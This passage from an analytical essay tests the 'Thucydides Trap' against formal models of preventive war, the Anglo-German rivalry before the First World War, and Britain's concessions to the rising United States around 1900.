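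| Chance now (p1) | Chance later (p2) | Cost of war (c) | War now | Peace, at most | Ruling state prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.3 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | Peace |
| 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 1.75 | War |
| 0.8 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.6 | 1 | Peace |

In a simple example, a ruling state and a rising state divide a prize worth 1 in each of two periods. The ruling state's chance of winning a war falls from 0.8 in the first period to 0.4 in the second, and war costs it 0.1. If it fights now, it can expect 2 × 0.8 − 0.1 = 1.5 over both periods. If it waits, it gets at most 1 now and 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3 later, a total of 1.3, so it attacks.

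Yet both states would prefer a peaceful deal. Suppose the rising state gave the ruling state the whole prize now and 0.6 of it later. The ruling state would get 1.6 instead of the 1.5 it can expect from war, and the rising state would get 0.4 instead of 0.3. But by the second period the ruling state would accept 0.3, so the rising state would offer only that. The ruling state can foresee that it would end up with 1.3 in total, less than it expects from war, so it rejects the deal.

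If the ruling state's chance of winning falls from 0.8 to 0.7, peace is worth 1.6 to it and war 1.5. If the chance falls by the same amount from 0.95 to 0.85, war is worth 1.8 and peace 1.75, so the ruling state attacks even though the two sides would never come near parity. A state that strong expects to win almost everything by fighting now, so being given the whole of today's prize adds too little to make up for a slightly worse settlement tomorrow. In this example, as long as c is no greater than p2, the ruling state attacks if the fall in its chance of winning is larger than its present chance of losing.

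A high cost of war can also keep the peace. With a fall from 0.8 to 0.4 and a cost of 1, peace is worth 1 to the ruling state and war is worth 0.6. But raising the cost from 0.1 to 0.4 leaves the case for war just as strong, because it reduces the value of fighting now and the value of the later settlement by the same amount. Above 0.4, the later settlement is already worth zero, so further increases reduce only the value of fighting, and once the cost passes 0.6 the ruling state prefers peace. The outcome therefore depends on how fast power shifts between one bargain and the next and on what a war would cost, which someone watching only for parity would miss.

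The example favours war because the rising state makes the offers and so keeps everything that the two states save by not fighting in the second period. If the ruling state made the second offer instead, it could keep p2 + c. Peace would then be worth 1.5 after a fall from 0.8 to 0.4, the same as war. After a fall from 0.95 to 0.85, peace would be worth 1.95, compared with 1.8 for war. War in this second case, far from parity, therefore depends on the rising state's bargaining position as well as on the shift in power.

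The other assumptions are also strong. Each state acts like a single person who cares only about the average result. Both know the odds of winning, the costs of war and the size of the coming shift in power. Nobody else can enforce a deal or join the war, victory permanently settles the dispute, and no agreement between the two states can slow the shift.

Powell's model has many periods, and the declining state makes the offers. In general, he finds that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power from one period to the next is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what the two sides together save by not fighting. If war destroys a share d of the prize and both states are patient, the declining state fights when the shift in the odds, D, satisfies D(1 − d) > d. If war destroyed 10 per cent of the prize, the shift would have to exceed about 11 percentage points to cause war, and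 if it destroyed 20 per cent, the shift would have to exceed 25. If war destroyed half the prize, no shift would be large enough, which is roughly the hope behind nuclear deterrence.

Krainin (2015) finds that relatively slow but persistent shifts in power can also cause preventive war, sometimes only after a delay. The commitment problem could therefore apply to the long transitions that interested Organski, and a decade of peaceful change is weaker evidence that peace will last than it seems.

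### When is a preventive war likely?

The rising state may be able to avoid war by limiting its own growth. In the example, neither state would need to fight if the rising state could keep the ruling state's later chance of winning at 0.7 instead of letting it fall to 0.4. Fearon sees a similar approach in the old European practice of compensation, in which a state that gained territory let its rivals gain some too. This works only if a state can reliably give up or share the sources of its strength, which is much easier with territory than with an economy.

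Concessions can also make the problem worse if they themselves shift the balance of power. In 1939 Stalin demanded some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought he needed to defend Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and the Winter War followed. Powell explains that a series of concessions need not end in war if each changes the military balance only slightly. The danger comes from a single concession, such as a mountain pass, that changes it greatly.

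Levy adds several conditions to the simple model. A declining state has more reason to fight if it expects the shift to be permanent and its rival to exploit it. Britain's leaders in the mid-1930s expected Germany's advantage to be temporary, which contributed to their decision to appease Hitler. A state also has less reason to fight if it can rebuild its own strength. Even without a complete power transition, a state may attack to stop a rival from crossing a military threshold. Israel bombed an Iraqi nuclear reactor in 1981 and a Syrian facility in 2007 to prevent such a sudden gain. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?* extends Fearon's argument to a sudden gain in power through AI.

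Most leaders who face a decline do not start a war over it. The United States, for example, did not attack the Soviet Union or China to stop either from getting nuclear weapons. Levy suggests that elected leaders in particular may prefer to wait, because a war now would hurt them politically, while the consequences of delay would fall on their successors. Bismarck said that preventive war was "like suicide for fear of death". But people tend to take bigger risks when trying to avoid a loss, which could make a desperate war more attractive than a simple calculation would suggest.

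The cost of staying at peace can also push a state towards war. In 1953 President Eisenhower wrote to his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that if the United States had to pay for deterrence indefinitely, the cost might "drive us to war" or into some form of dictatorship. Powell treats this as a separate mechanism, in which a state may be able to deter its rival every year and still decide that one war would be cheaper than an endless arms race. Unlike the worked example, this mechanism does not require a shift in the balance of power.

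Preventive war is difficult to test statistically because it depends on what leaders expect. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* points out that most data record only the power that states already have. According to Levy, the usual indicators, like troop numbers and economic output, do not adequately capture changes such as the completion of the Trans-Siberian Railway, which worried Japan in 1904. The statistical evidence that declining states rarely strike first is therefore less decisive than Rhamey suggests.

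Case studies examine leaders' reasoning more closely, but leaders usually have several motives. *Putin's Preventive War* uses the theory to interpret Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, while acknowledging that historians will argue over how much of the decision came from strategy and how much from nationalist or imperialist ideology. A preventive motive is also convenient to claim afterwards because it presents an attack as a kind of self-defence.

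### Necessary, sufficient or just more likely?

Organski and Jacek Kugler argued that war between the leading powers could not happen without a power transition. The wars Chan lists that happened without one count against this claim, and he also argues that a transition does not always lead to war. Levy, in DiCicco and colleagues, agrees with him on both points.

The preventive motive is not a sufficient cause of war either. Levy cannot think of a war that it caused on its own, so he prefers to treat it as one influence on a decision rather than to call "preventive war" a type of war. Fearon also thinks it usually works together with other causes, by making leaders more willing to take a risk they would otherwise avoid.

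Levy points out that showing power shifts to be neither necessary nor sufficient for war does not settle how much they matter, though critics of the Trap sometimes go no further. Such a cause can still make an event much more likely, as smoking does with lung cancer.

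## Did Anglo-German rivalry cause the First World War?

In *Destined for War*, Allison calls Germany's challenge to Britain before 1914 the "closest analogue" to the stand-off between China and the United States. Maurer (2017) points out in *Thucydides and the Tragedy of Athens* that Allison gives this case closer attention than most of his others. Britain and Germany distrusted each other and ended up at war, but the war began with a quarrel between Austria-Hungary and Serbia. By the time Britain joined, a week after the first declaration of war, Germany, Russia and France were already in it. If the Trap explains this case, Anglo-German rivalry must have shaped at least some of the decisions that turned a Balkan quarrel into a world war.

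### Allison's version of the story

Germany became a single state in 1871 and industrialised very quickly. According to the Belfer Center's case file, its share of world manufacturing rose from 4.8 per cent in 1860 to 14.8 per cent in 1913, while Britain's fell from 19.9 to 13.6 per cent. Germany's manufacturing output therefore rose from about a quarter of Britain's to 109 per cent of it. Before unification Germany made half as much steel as Britain, and by 1914 it made twice as much.

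Otto von Bismarck, the chancellor who had unified Germany, acquired some colonies in the 1880s without much enthusiasm. Kaiser Wilhelm II, who dismissed him in 1890, wanted Germany to become a "World Power" and thought this required a great navy, which Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz planned. According to 1914-1918-online's *Naval Race between Germany and Great Britain, 1898-1912* (2015), the navy laws of 1898 and 1900 aimed at two German capital ships, the largest class of warship, for every three British ones. Tirpitz thought a fleet of that size would have a real chance in a defensive war in the North Sea, and that Britain would then prefer to accept Germany as an equal empire.

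The plan's obvious weakness was that for some years the fleet would be large enough to alarm Britain but too small to fight it. Chancellor Bernhard von Bülow told Wilhelm that Germany was in the position of the Athenians, who had to finish their Long Walls before Sparta could stop them. Wilhelm answered that he had often used the same example. Maurer, who quotes the exchange, concludes that having read Thucydides does not protect against strategic folly. The exchange also shows that Germany's leaders feared a preventive attack by Britain, the ruling power, but Britain never launched one.

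The naval race became open between 1905 and 1908. Britain launched HMS *Dreadnought*, a battleship so powerful that it made older ones nearly obsolete, and Germany began building the new type. In 1908 Germany raised its rate from three large ships a year to four. The following year many in Britain suspected that Germany was secretly building even faster, and the British government responded with a huge building programme. By the outbreak of war, Britain had 45 dreadnoughts and battlecruisers built or under construction. Germany had 26, four short of the two-thirds of Britain's total that Tirpitz wanted.

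Allison's best evidence that the German fleet frightened British leaders comes from the Earl of Selborne, the minister in charge of the navy, who wrote in 1902 that the fleet was being "carefully built up from the point of view of war with us". The Belfer Center also quotes the historian Margaret MacMillan, who argues that the naval race backfired on Germany. Britain outbuilt Germany, gave up its preferred distance from Europe and moved closer to France and Russia.

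Selborne was early, however. According to 1914-1918-online, until well after 1906 British naval planners were thinking mainly about possible confrontations with France and Russia, defending a worldwide empire and saving money. Britain's agreements with France in 1904 and Russia in 1907 settled long-standing colonial disputes that had little to do with Germany. The German fleet gave Britain good reason to keep and deepen those friendships, but it explains less about why they began.

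### What did Crowe and Sanderson disagree about?

Allison's other famous source is Eyre Crowe, a senior clerk in the Foreign Office who was born in Leipzig to a German mother. Crowe finished his memorandum on Britain's relations with France and Germany on 1 January 1907. In an extract published as *Perceptions of German Foreign Policy in England*, Crowe (1907) starts with geography, arguing that Britain's survival depended on having the strongest navy because it was an island with a vast overseas empire.

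Crowe then gave two possible explanations of German policy, in the passage that best fits Allison's argument. Germany might be deliberately seeking to dominate Europe and the seas, or its leaders might have no such plan and simply be promoting German trade, culture and influence wherever they saw an opening. He thought Britain did not have to decide between them, because a Germany without a plan could adopt one at any time, and a Germany that became dominant by accident would be just as dangerous as one that had planned it.

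Much of the rest of Crowe's memorandum fits the Thucydides Trap less well. Crowe blamed two decades of friction on German behaviour, which he compared to that of a professional blackmailer who comes back for more each time the victim pays. He accepted that a vigorous country had a right to grow, and that Germany could build whatever navy it thought it needed. He did not want a weak Germany, since France and Russia might then dominate Europe. He advised Britain to stop making concessions for nothing, to build two ships for every German one, and to make clear which interests it would defend. According to an essay from Classics of Strategy, he assured his readers that there was little reason to fear an armed conflict. Crowe worried about what Germany might become, but he did not think its growth was leading the two countries to war.

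Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as head of the Foreign Office, wrote a reply in February. He went through Crowe's list of German offences and found several cases in which Germany had a reasonable complaint or had behaved no worse than anyone else. Germany had been a great power for only 35 years, he wrote, and was naturally impatient for recognition. He thought Britain had a habit of seeing a threat in every change. The Empire must look to a foreigner reading the British press like a giant sprawled across the globe with "gouty fingers and toes", screaming whenever anybody came near. Sanderson thought it would be a misfortune if Germans came to believe that Britain would block them wherever they tried to expand.

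Sanderson and Crowe differed more in tone than in the policy they advised. Sanderson also opposed giving Germany anything important except as part of a bargain, and Crowe wrote in the margin of Sanderson's paper that he agreed with most of its final paragraph. They disagreed about how much of the trouble Britain had caused. Sir Edward Grey, the foreign secretary, called Crowe's paper "most valuable" and sent it to the prime minister and other senior ministers. Crowe's superior, Sir Charles Hardinge, decided to do nothing further with Sanderson's.

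A history of Anglo-French relations published by Flamborough Manor argues that historians have consistently overstated Crowe's influence on British policy and that Grey was in control of his officials by 1911 at the latest. Crowe's memorandum is good evidence of how an able official reasoned about a rising power, but much weaker evidence of why the cabinet went to war seven years later.

### Was the rivalry fading before the war?

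Levy and Chan both think that Allison focuses on the wrong rivalry. In the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, Levy says that the naval race was basically over by 1911–12, when Germany turned back to the Continent and its tensions with Britain eased. He thinks the bad feeling left by the race mattered, but much less than the competition between the continental powers. Chan argues that in both world wars Germany was mainly trying to dominate Europe, not to take Britain's place in the world.

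The naval race ended because Germany could not keep up. Britain's Liberal government raised taxes in 1909, partly to pay for battleships, and accepted the constitutional crisis that followed. The German government found it much harder to raise new revenue, and a growing number of critics wanted the money spent on the army. 1914-1918-online describes the contest as decided almost as soon as it started, although Tirpitz and his colleagues refused to admit it.

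The Anglo-German naval race ended without a treaty. In February 1912 Britain sent its war minister, Richard Haldane, to Berlin to explore a deal. Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a continental war, and Britain wanted fewer German warships. Neither would accept the other's terms. Yet relations improved afterwards. The two governments worked together to contain the Balkan wars of 1912–13, negotiated over the future of Portugal's African colonies, and in June 1914 reached an agreement about the railway Germany was building towards Baghdad.

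Otte (2013), in *Détente 1914*, describes a plan that historians had missed. Grey's private secretary, Sir William Tyrrell, was planning a secret visit to Germany in the summer of 1914 to improve relations, but it never took place. Otte argues that antagonism with Germany was not British policymakers' central concern, and that how they dealt with Berlin depended on their relations with Russia. The revival of Russian power after 1912 gave British officials a reason to seek better relations with Germany.

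The improvement in Anglo-German relations had limits. The historian Richard Crampton called his book on it *The Hollow Détente*. In December 1912, after Haldane warned that Britain would not stand by while Germany crushed France, a furious Wilhelm summoned his military and naval chiefs. Helmuth von Moltke, the chief of the general staff, said that war was unavoidable and that the sooner it came, the better. Tirpitz asked for another year and a half to get the navy ready. Historians disagree about whether anything came of the meeting, but it strongly suggests that Germany's leaders still regarded Britain as a likely enemy.

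Even a shallow détente is hard to reconcile with the Trap. German industry kept growing after 1912, so if the shift in economic power caused the tension, relations should have kept getting worse. Allison could answer that Britain relaxed because it had beaten off the challenge at sea, where it cared most. That is the best reply I can find, but it means that by 1914 Germany was no longer gaining on Britain in the naval race, which had caused most of the alarm.

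### Germany's fear of Russia

Germany's military position against Russia was weakening. Russia had lost a war to Japan in 1905 and then gone through a revolution, but by about 1910 it was recovering fast. In 1913 it announced a "grand programme" to enlarge its army. According to the Belfer Center, observers expected Russian troops to outnumber German ones by three to one in 1917. French loans were also paying for railways that would let Russia mobilise in two weeks.

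The railways mattered because of Germany's war plan. Russia and France were allies, so Germany expected to fight both. It intended to defeat France quickly and then move its armies east, assuming Russia would need six weeks to get ready. If Russia could be ready in two weeks, the plan would fail. Many German leaders therefore argued for a preventive war while they thought Germany could still win.

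Levy argues in DiCicco and colleagues that German leaders feared a war on two fronts, not a war with Russia alone, which makes the alliance between France and Russia essential to the explanation. Germany's problem in 1914 therefore involved at least three states, whereas the Trap describes only two.

Russia's decision not to wait until it was stronger is also puzzling. Levy suggests that concern for its reputation and alliances can still lead a rising power to bargain hard. Russia had already given way once, in 1909, when Germany insisted that it accept Austria-Hungary's annexation of Bosnia. Its leaders did not want to abandon Serbia and be humiliated again.

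Allison takes this into account. His team argues that the case file's second Trap, between Germany and Russia, became "interlocked" with the one between Germany and Britain. Germany went to war to save its ally and stop Russia's rise. Its plan required attacking France, and a German victory there would have upset the balance of power that Britain was determined to protect. The team holds that the two rivalries together were the main reason a regional conflict became a continental one.

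An account that includes the German-Russian rivalry is much better than one based on Britain and Germany alone, but Levy complains that the book's chapter on the war hardly uses it. The chapter gives that rivalry a few pages at the end, which he says read like a last-minute addition made to satisfy a reviewer. If fear of Russia drove the German decisions of July 1914, then steel output, battleships and Crowe's memorandum, which make the parallel with China so striking, explain the Anglo-German rivalry, which was the less decisive of the two.

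### Where did the rivalry matter in July 1914?

The crisis lasted a little over five weeks, and Anglo-German rivalry mattered much more at the end than at the beginning.

| Date (1914) | Decision or event | Part played by Anglo-German rivalry |
|---|---|---|
| 28 June | A Bosnian Serb kills Archduke Franz Ferdinand, heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, in Sarajevo | None |
| 5–6 July | Germany promises Austria-Hungary its full support, the "blank cheque" | Indirect, through German fears of encirclement |
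| 23–28 July | Austria-Hungary sends Serbia an ultimatum, rejects the reply and declares war | Very little |
| 30 July | Russia orders general mobilisation | Very little |
| 1–3 August | Germany declares war on Russia, then on France | Little; Germany still hopes that Britain will stay out |
| 2 August | Britain promises to protect the French coast from the German fleet | Strong |
| 4 August | Germany invades Belgium, and Britain declares war | Considerable, together with Belgium and the balance of power |

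Germany gave the blank cheque mainly because it feared that Austria-Hungary, its only dependable ally, would collapse if it did not crush its enemies in the Balkans, leaving Germany to face a stronger Russia alone. Britain mattered to this calculation as one of the powers that seemed to be encircling Germany. In the spring of 1914 Britain and Russia began discussing naval cooperation, and the German government knew about the talks from intelligence obtained in the Russian embassy in London. The talks were modest, but they made the encirclement look tighter.

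1914-1918-online makes a stronger claim for the naval race. It argues that losing the race added to the German elite's panic about their country's future as a world power, and that this panic was a necessary condition for the risks Germany took in July 1914, although the race did not cause the decision for war. The panic is well documented, but it is harder to show that it was necessary, because Russia's army and railways alone gave German generals enough reason to panic.

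Once the crisis became serious, Germany tried to keep Britain out. On 29 July Chancellor Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg offered to take no French territory in Europe if Britain stayed neutral, but he would not extend the offer to France's colonies. The Lonsdale Battalion's *Great Britain and the War* reproduces Grey's answer, refusing to stand by while Germany beat France and took its colonies. Germany would not have made this offer if it had wanted a showdown with Britain.

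Wilhelm's reaction to a mistaken report on 1 August also suggests that he wanted to keep Britain out of the war. The German ambassador in London reported that Britain might stay neutral, and keep France neutral too, if Germany did not attack in the west. Wilhelm, who had built a fleet against Britain, was delighted and wanted to send the whole army against Russia. Moltke protested that he could not rearrange the deployment of a million men at the last moment, and by that night it was clear that Britain had made no such offer.

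Germany also blamed Russia in public. Books of Jeremiah's *British Reaction to Official Statement of the German Government* reproduces Britain's reply to that charge. The German statement was propaganda, and it helped the government present the war to German socialists as defence against the tsar. It shows which enemy the government thought would best justify the war at home, but not necessarily which one it feared most.

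### Why did Britain join?

Allison's case is strongest on Britain's decision to enter the war. As late as 1 August, the cabinet would not commit to fighting for France. Many Liberal ministers wanted to spend money on social reform, not arms, and did not want to join a war that had started in the Balkans. But on 2 August the cabinet agreed that the navy would protect the French coast if the German fleet attacked it.

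That promise came directly out of the naval race. In 1912 Britain had brought battleships home from the Mediterranean to face Germany in the North Sea, while France had concentrated its fleet in the Mediterranean. Neither country had formally promised to help the other, but France's northern coast was now almost undefended, and Grey believed that Britain was honour-bound to defend it.

The German army then did more to unite the cabinet than the German navy had, and only two ministers finally resigned. Maurer thinks Allison pays too little attention to the offensive on land, and argues that only the advance through Belgium persuaded the Liberals to fight. Britain had guaranteed Belgian neutrality by treaty in 1839. Belgium also lay across the Channel, and Germany would control the opposite coast if it beat France.

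Britain might have fought even without a naval race. Levy points out in DiCicco and colleagues that for centuries it had tried to stop any one state from dominating the Continent, for fear that such a state would have the resources to challenge it at sea. Flamborough Manor also mentions the interpretation that British interests alone would have required Britain to support France against an unprovoked attack. On this view, Britain would have opposed any country that tried to do what Germany did in August 1914, even one that was not rising and had no fleet.

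In 1870 Britain stayed neutral while Prussia and its German allies defeated France. By 1914 it regarded another German victory over France as intolerable, and the growth of German power must be part of the reason. The comparison does not isolate the effect of that growth, because both sides respected Belgium's neutrality in 1870, whereas Germany invaded Belgium in 1914. It does suggest that British governments did not automatically act to preserve the balance of power.

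The détente may even have made the war more likely. The political scientist Sean Lynn-Jones argued in 1986 that better relations encouraged German leaders to hope for British neutrality, and so weakened the one threat that might have deterred them. If he is right, a little more open hostility between London and Berlin might have helped to keep the peace in 1914, a possibility the Thucydides Trap does not account for.

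### How deep was the antagonism?

Paul Kennedy made the fullest case for the rivalry as a cause of the war in *The Rise of the Anglo-German Antagonism* (1980). He traced it from 1860 through trade, colonies, newspapers, political parties and pressure groups, and concluded that its deepest cause was economic. Germany had become much stronger relative to Britain, and its leaders wanted a position in the world to match. The Belfer Center quotes his judgement that Britain fought to preserve the existing order while Germany, from a mixture of offensive and defensive motives, was trying to change it. For these two countries, the war continued a struggle that had lasted fifteen or twenty years.

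Kennedy's argument explains why British ministers, when they had to choose, expected the worst from a German victory. It does not depend on either government wanting war in July 1914. Mahajan, in *Nurturing entente 1907–14*, cites Kennedy's image of the German fleet as a sharp knife held a few inches from Britain's jugular vein. A threat that close affected how the British interpreted everything else Germany did, even after Britain had outbuilt the German fleet.

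There is also good evidence that public hostility continued after Britain had won the naval race. 1914-1918-online describes how navy leagues, fleet reviews and ship launches had made sea power a matter of national identity in both countries. This hostility left diplomats less room to recognise the two countries' shared interests.

Christopher Clark's *The Sleepwalkers* (2012) opens in Belgrade in 1903, with the murder of the Serbian king by a group of army officers, some of whom later had links to the Sarajevo assassination. Clark is more interested in how the war came about than in its deepest cause. He describes several governments, often divided and badly informed, reacting to one another until a local crisis became a general war. Alliances and the Balkans matter far more in his account than the gap between British and German steel production.

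Otte also rejects the idea that the war was inevitable. He acknowledges that Kennedy's book has "cast a long shadow" over the debate, and cites a 2011 article by Jan Rüger as an attempt to reassert its interpretation. Historians disagree partly because they study different sides of the rivalry. According to 1914-1918-online, those who study German world policy and battleship building still take the challenge to Britain very seriously, while many historians of the Royal Navy and the British Empire have come to play it down. Both may be right about their own side, because Britain could have been the main target of Germany's naval plans and still had other concerns.

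Individual choices also helped turn Germany's growth into a quarrel with Britain. Industry made a large fleet affordable, but Germany did not have to build one. Maurer agrees with the political scientists Daniel Byman and Kenneth Pollack that there would have been no naval programme without Wilhelm. In *Security Dilemma, Strategic Imbalance and Imperial Germany’s Fragile Rise*, a Chinese study of the same history, Xu (2016) likewise argues that failures and errors in German policy contributed greatly to the war. This lesson is more encouraging for a rising power than Allison's, because a country can avoid another's mistakes more easily than it can stop growing.

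Kennedy and Clark are partly answering different questions. The long Anglo-German antagonism helps to explain why Britain joined and why the war became a world war, but it does little to explain why Austria-Hungary attacked Serbia, why Russia mobilised or why Germany thought 1914 was a better year to fight than 1917. A continental war could well have broken out that summer even if Germany had built no dreadnoughts.

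### Which country is Germany today?

People who compare 1914 with the present usually match China with Germany and the United States with Britain. The comparison fits the naval race but not the decision to start a war. Germany was rising relative to Britain, but in July 1914 it acted out of fear that Russia would overtake it.

Judging by that part of the history, the United States could be in Germany's position if its leaders believed that China's military growth would soon make a war unwinnable. So could China, if its leaders decided that their country's best years were ending and its rivals were arming faster. Either could also have an ally or partner whose local quarrel it felt unable to ignore, as Germany did with Austria-Hungary and Russia did with Serbia. We could not tell from which country is growing faster which one is more likely to decide that it cannot risk waiting.

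## Why did Britain give way to the United States but not to Germany?

Between 1870 and 1914 Britain faced two rising powers at once. It went to war with Germany but stayed at peace with the United States, which overtook it by a much wider margin. Because the ruling power and the decades are the same, the two cases are the closest thing to a controlled test in Allison's list.

Most of the American figures come from the Belfer Center. In a 1909 House of Commons debate, recorded in Hansard as *Naval Defence Two Power Standard*, Prime Minister H. H. Asquith compared the American and German fleets.

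| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Economy | GDP above Britain's from the 1870s, and above the whole British Empire's by 1916 | Manufacturing output 9 per cent above Britain's in 1913 |
| Heavy industry by 1914 | About three times Britain's iron and steel output and energy use | Twice Britain's steel output |
| Navy | Tonnage nearly tripled, 1900–10; more battleships than Germany in 1909 | Fewer battleships than the United States in 1909 |
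| Distance from Britain | About 3,000 miles | 300–400 miles |
| Outcome | No war | First World War |

Anyone judging by size alone would have expected Britain to worry more about the Americans.

### How close did Britain and America come to war?

Peace between Britain and the United States was not certain. The two countries went to war in 1812 and nearly fought again in 1845 over Oregon, which they had governed jointly. In *Safe Passage* (2018), a talk published by the Henry Jackson Society, the American foreign-policy scholar Kori Schake said that President James Polk dropped his claim to sole control only when Britain began marching soldiers west and gathering a fleet to bombard American cities.

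The American Civil War brought another crisis in 1861, when a Union warship stopped a British steamer, the *Trent*, and seized two Confederate envoys. According to *Our Brothers Across the Ocean* (Adams, 2002), a study of British diplomacy based on the government's archives, British shipyards then built three cruisers for the Confederacy. But Britain never recognised the Confederacy or joined the war. Lord Salisbury, the prime minister at the end of the century, came to regret this. He reflected in 1902 that intervention, in effect a preventive war, could have reduced American power to a manageable size, but "two such chances are not given to a nation".

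Schake told Nelson, in *Bow to the Hegemon*, that war between Britain and the United States was most likely in 1895, over the border between Venezuela and British Guiana. Venezuela had hired an American lobbyist, who filled newspapers with complaints that President Grover Cleveland was failing to enforce the Monroe Doctrine. This was the American declaration of 1823 against further European colonisation in the Americas. In July, Secretary of State Richard Olney demanded that Britain accept arbitration and declared the United States "practically sovereign on this continent". Salisbury took more than four months to reply, and then refused.

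On 17 December 1895 Cleveland asked Congress to fund a commission to draw the border between Venezuela and British Guiana, and implied that the United States would fight to uphold it. Congress backed him, and the New York Stock Exchange panicked. The American navy had six ships in the Caribbean, and Schake is certain that it would have lost to the British navy. In January Salisbury warned his finance minister that war with America in the near future was "something more than a possibility", but he still accepted arbitration.

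In 1899 the arbitrators gave Britain most of the disputed land. But Britain had conceded, as Teaching American History's *The Olney Corollary* points out, that Washington could apparently act as the arbiter of quarrels throughout the Americas.

### What else did Britain concede?

The Earl of Selborne's alarm at the German fleet in 1902 is among Allison's best evidence. A year earlier, Selborne had thought the Americans could easily afford a navy larger than Britain's, and concluded, "I would never quarrel with the United States if I could possibly avoid it."

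The Two-Power Standard required Britain to have as many battleships as the next two naval powers combined. In September 1901 Lord Selborne, First Lord of the Admiralty, told the cabinet that this would be beyond Britain's strength if the Americans built all they could. The Admiralty quietly left the United States out of the calculation, to the dismay of the War Office. In 1904 the First Sea Lord, the navy's professional head, advised using "all possible means" to avoid war with the United States. He wrote that Britain was bound to lose such a war and that preparing for it would be "an utter waste of time".

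Meanwhile, Britain was giving up its treaty rights in Central America. An 1850 treaty had barred either country from building a canal there alone. During its war with Spain in 1898, the United States needed two months to bring one warship from San Francisco to the Caribbean, and it now wanted a canal under its own control. The Admiralty advised that such a canal was not in Britain's interest, but the cabinet agreed to it.

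British patience had limits. When the Senate amended the canal treaty without consulting London, the foreign secretary, Lord Lansdowne, rejected the new version. Adams shows that he objected mainly to the Senate's manners. Lansdowne complained that the amendments had been "thrown down upon the floor" for Britain to pick up and swallow. By November 1901 the two governments had agreed on a replacement that gave the United States the sole right to build the canal.

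Canada had wanted Britain to withhold concessions on the canal until the Americans compromised over the Alaskan border. London refused to link the two issues, and in 1903 it conceded on Alaska as well. The Belfer Center quotes the historian Anne Orde's judgment that by the end of that year Britain had accepted American supremacy "from Venezuela to Alaska" and received nothing in return. Britain did benefit greatly in one way, though, because it could move forces from the Americas to places where it needed them more.

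### Distance, allies and nearer threats

Asquith told the Commons in 1909 that the American fleet did not count towards the Two-Power Standard because ships based 3,000 miles away, with no coaling stations on the way, were less dangerous than ships based 300 or 400 miles away. In a letter to the newspapers that spring, Winston Churchill, president of the Board of Trade in the same government, had left out the American fleet because of friendship with the United States. He thought no "humanly conceivable" combination against Britain would include the American navy.

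Distance explains quite well why German battleships alarmed Britain more than American ones did. It cannot explain why relations with America improved, since the Atlantic had been just as wide in 1812. The Americans could also easily hurt Britain through Canada, which had some 4,000 miles of open frontier, even though Britain itself was hard for them to reach. The writer Goldwin Smith warned in 1901 that a single hostile gunboat on Lake Superior could cut the Canadian Pacific Railway in two.

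The Belfer Center also notes that Britain had no rival to the United States in the Western Hemisphere to enlist, whereas it could turn to France and Russia against Germany. The Confederacy had been the one possible exception, and it was gone by 1865. The lack of an ally helps explain Salisbury's regret, but it did not create friendship by itself, since Britain and America remained on bad terms for another thirty years.

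In *The Future of U.S.-China Relations Begins at Home* (Cato Unbound, 2018), a reply to Schake, Allison argues that Britain put up with American insults mainly because it saw Germany and Russia as direct threats to its survival. The timing partly supports him. On 3 January 1896, less than three weeks after Cleveland's message, Kaiser Wilhelm congratulated the president of the Transvaal on defeating a British raid. An encyclopedia entry, *Venezuela Boundary Dispute*, also links Salisbury's softer tone to his troubles in Europe and South Africa.

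But Germany matters less to the early concessions than Allison suggests. It did not pass its first big navy law until 1898. In late 1900 Britain still put Germany and the United States in the same category, and had not decided which of them it could accommodate. That November, as he took over the Foreign Office, Lansdowne wrote to his ambassadors in Berlin and Washington on the same day that he hoped for good relations with each country. In December Selborne was still measuring the British navy against France and Russia, and deliberately left aside the growing fleets of Germany, Japan and the United States.

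Britain also treated the United States and Germany differently because they wanted different things from it. Allison distinguishes Britain's vital interests, which were essential to its survival or wellbeing, from interests that were merely long-standing or strongly felt. He thinks Canada was its only vital interest in the Americas, so Britain could give up a canal or its naval lead in the Caribbean. It could not so easily promise Germany neutrality in a European war. The distinction is persuasive, although it is easier to draw once we know which interests Britain defended.

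### Was America satisfied, or simply familiar?

Power transition theorists argue that Britain gave way to the United States because the Americans were satisfied with the British-led order and, in Levy's words in the roundtable by DiCicco and colleagues, "only wanted a bigger piece of the pie". Levy quotes Tammen and his co-authors, who attribute this satisfaction to shared institutions, America's distance from European politics and the profits British investors made in the United States. They add that Britain worried less about American growth because it understood that the Americans were satisfied.

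The United States hardly seemed contented in those years. Allison lists the war with Spain, support for the coup that created Panama, a threat of war against Britain and Germany over Venezuela, and Theodore Roosevelt's claim to a right to intervene anywhere in the hemisphere. Schake says that the United States flouted British rules wherever it could get away with it. The theory could still be right if the United States objected only to the order in its own region and accepted the wider system of trade and finance. But Germany also prospered under that system, so contentment with it does not distinguish the two countries.

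Schake's own explanation is that Britain and America had come to resemble each other. She writes in Cato Unbound's *How International Hegemony Changes Hands* (2018) that Britain became a democracy in roughly the same years as America became an empire. Each now looked familiar to the other and different from everyone else, which gave politicians room to compromise. She cites an open letter to Congress in favour of arbitration, signed by 354 members of Parliament, and a British public that saw war with America as fratricide. Arthur Balfour, Salisbury's nephew and successor, said during the Venezuela crisis that such a war would have "some of the unnatural horror of a civil war".

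Balfour meant what he said about Anglo-Saxon kinship, and he wrote much the same in private. Lansdowne, who made most of the later concessions, seems not to have cared about it. Adams found no talk of kinship in his private letters, only in public speeches when relations with Washington needed help. Yet the two men pursued nearly the same policy. Joseph Chamberlain, the colonial secretary, called for an Anglo-Saxon alliance in 1898, but he was also the main advocate of joining Germany's alliance in those years. His sense of kinship did not lead him to choose one rising power over the other.

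The affection was also stronger in Britain than in America. In their 1900 platform, the Democrats attacked the government for an "ill concealed" alliance with England. Some of the American goodwill rested on the belief that British warships had shielded the American fleet from the Germans at Manila in 1898, but according to Adams they had not.

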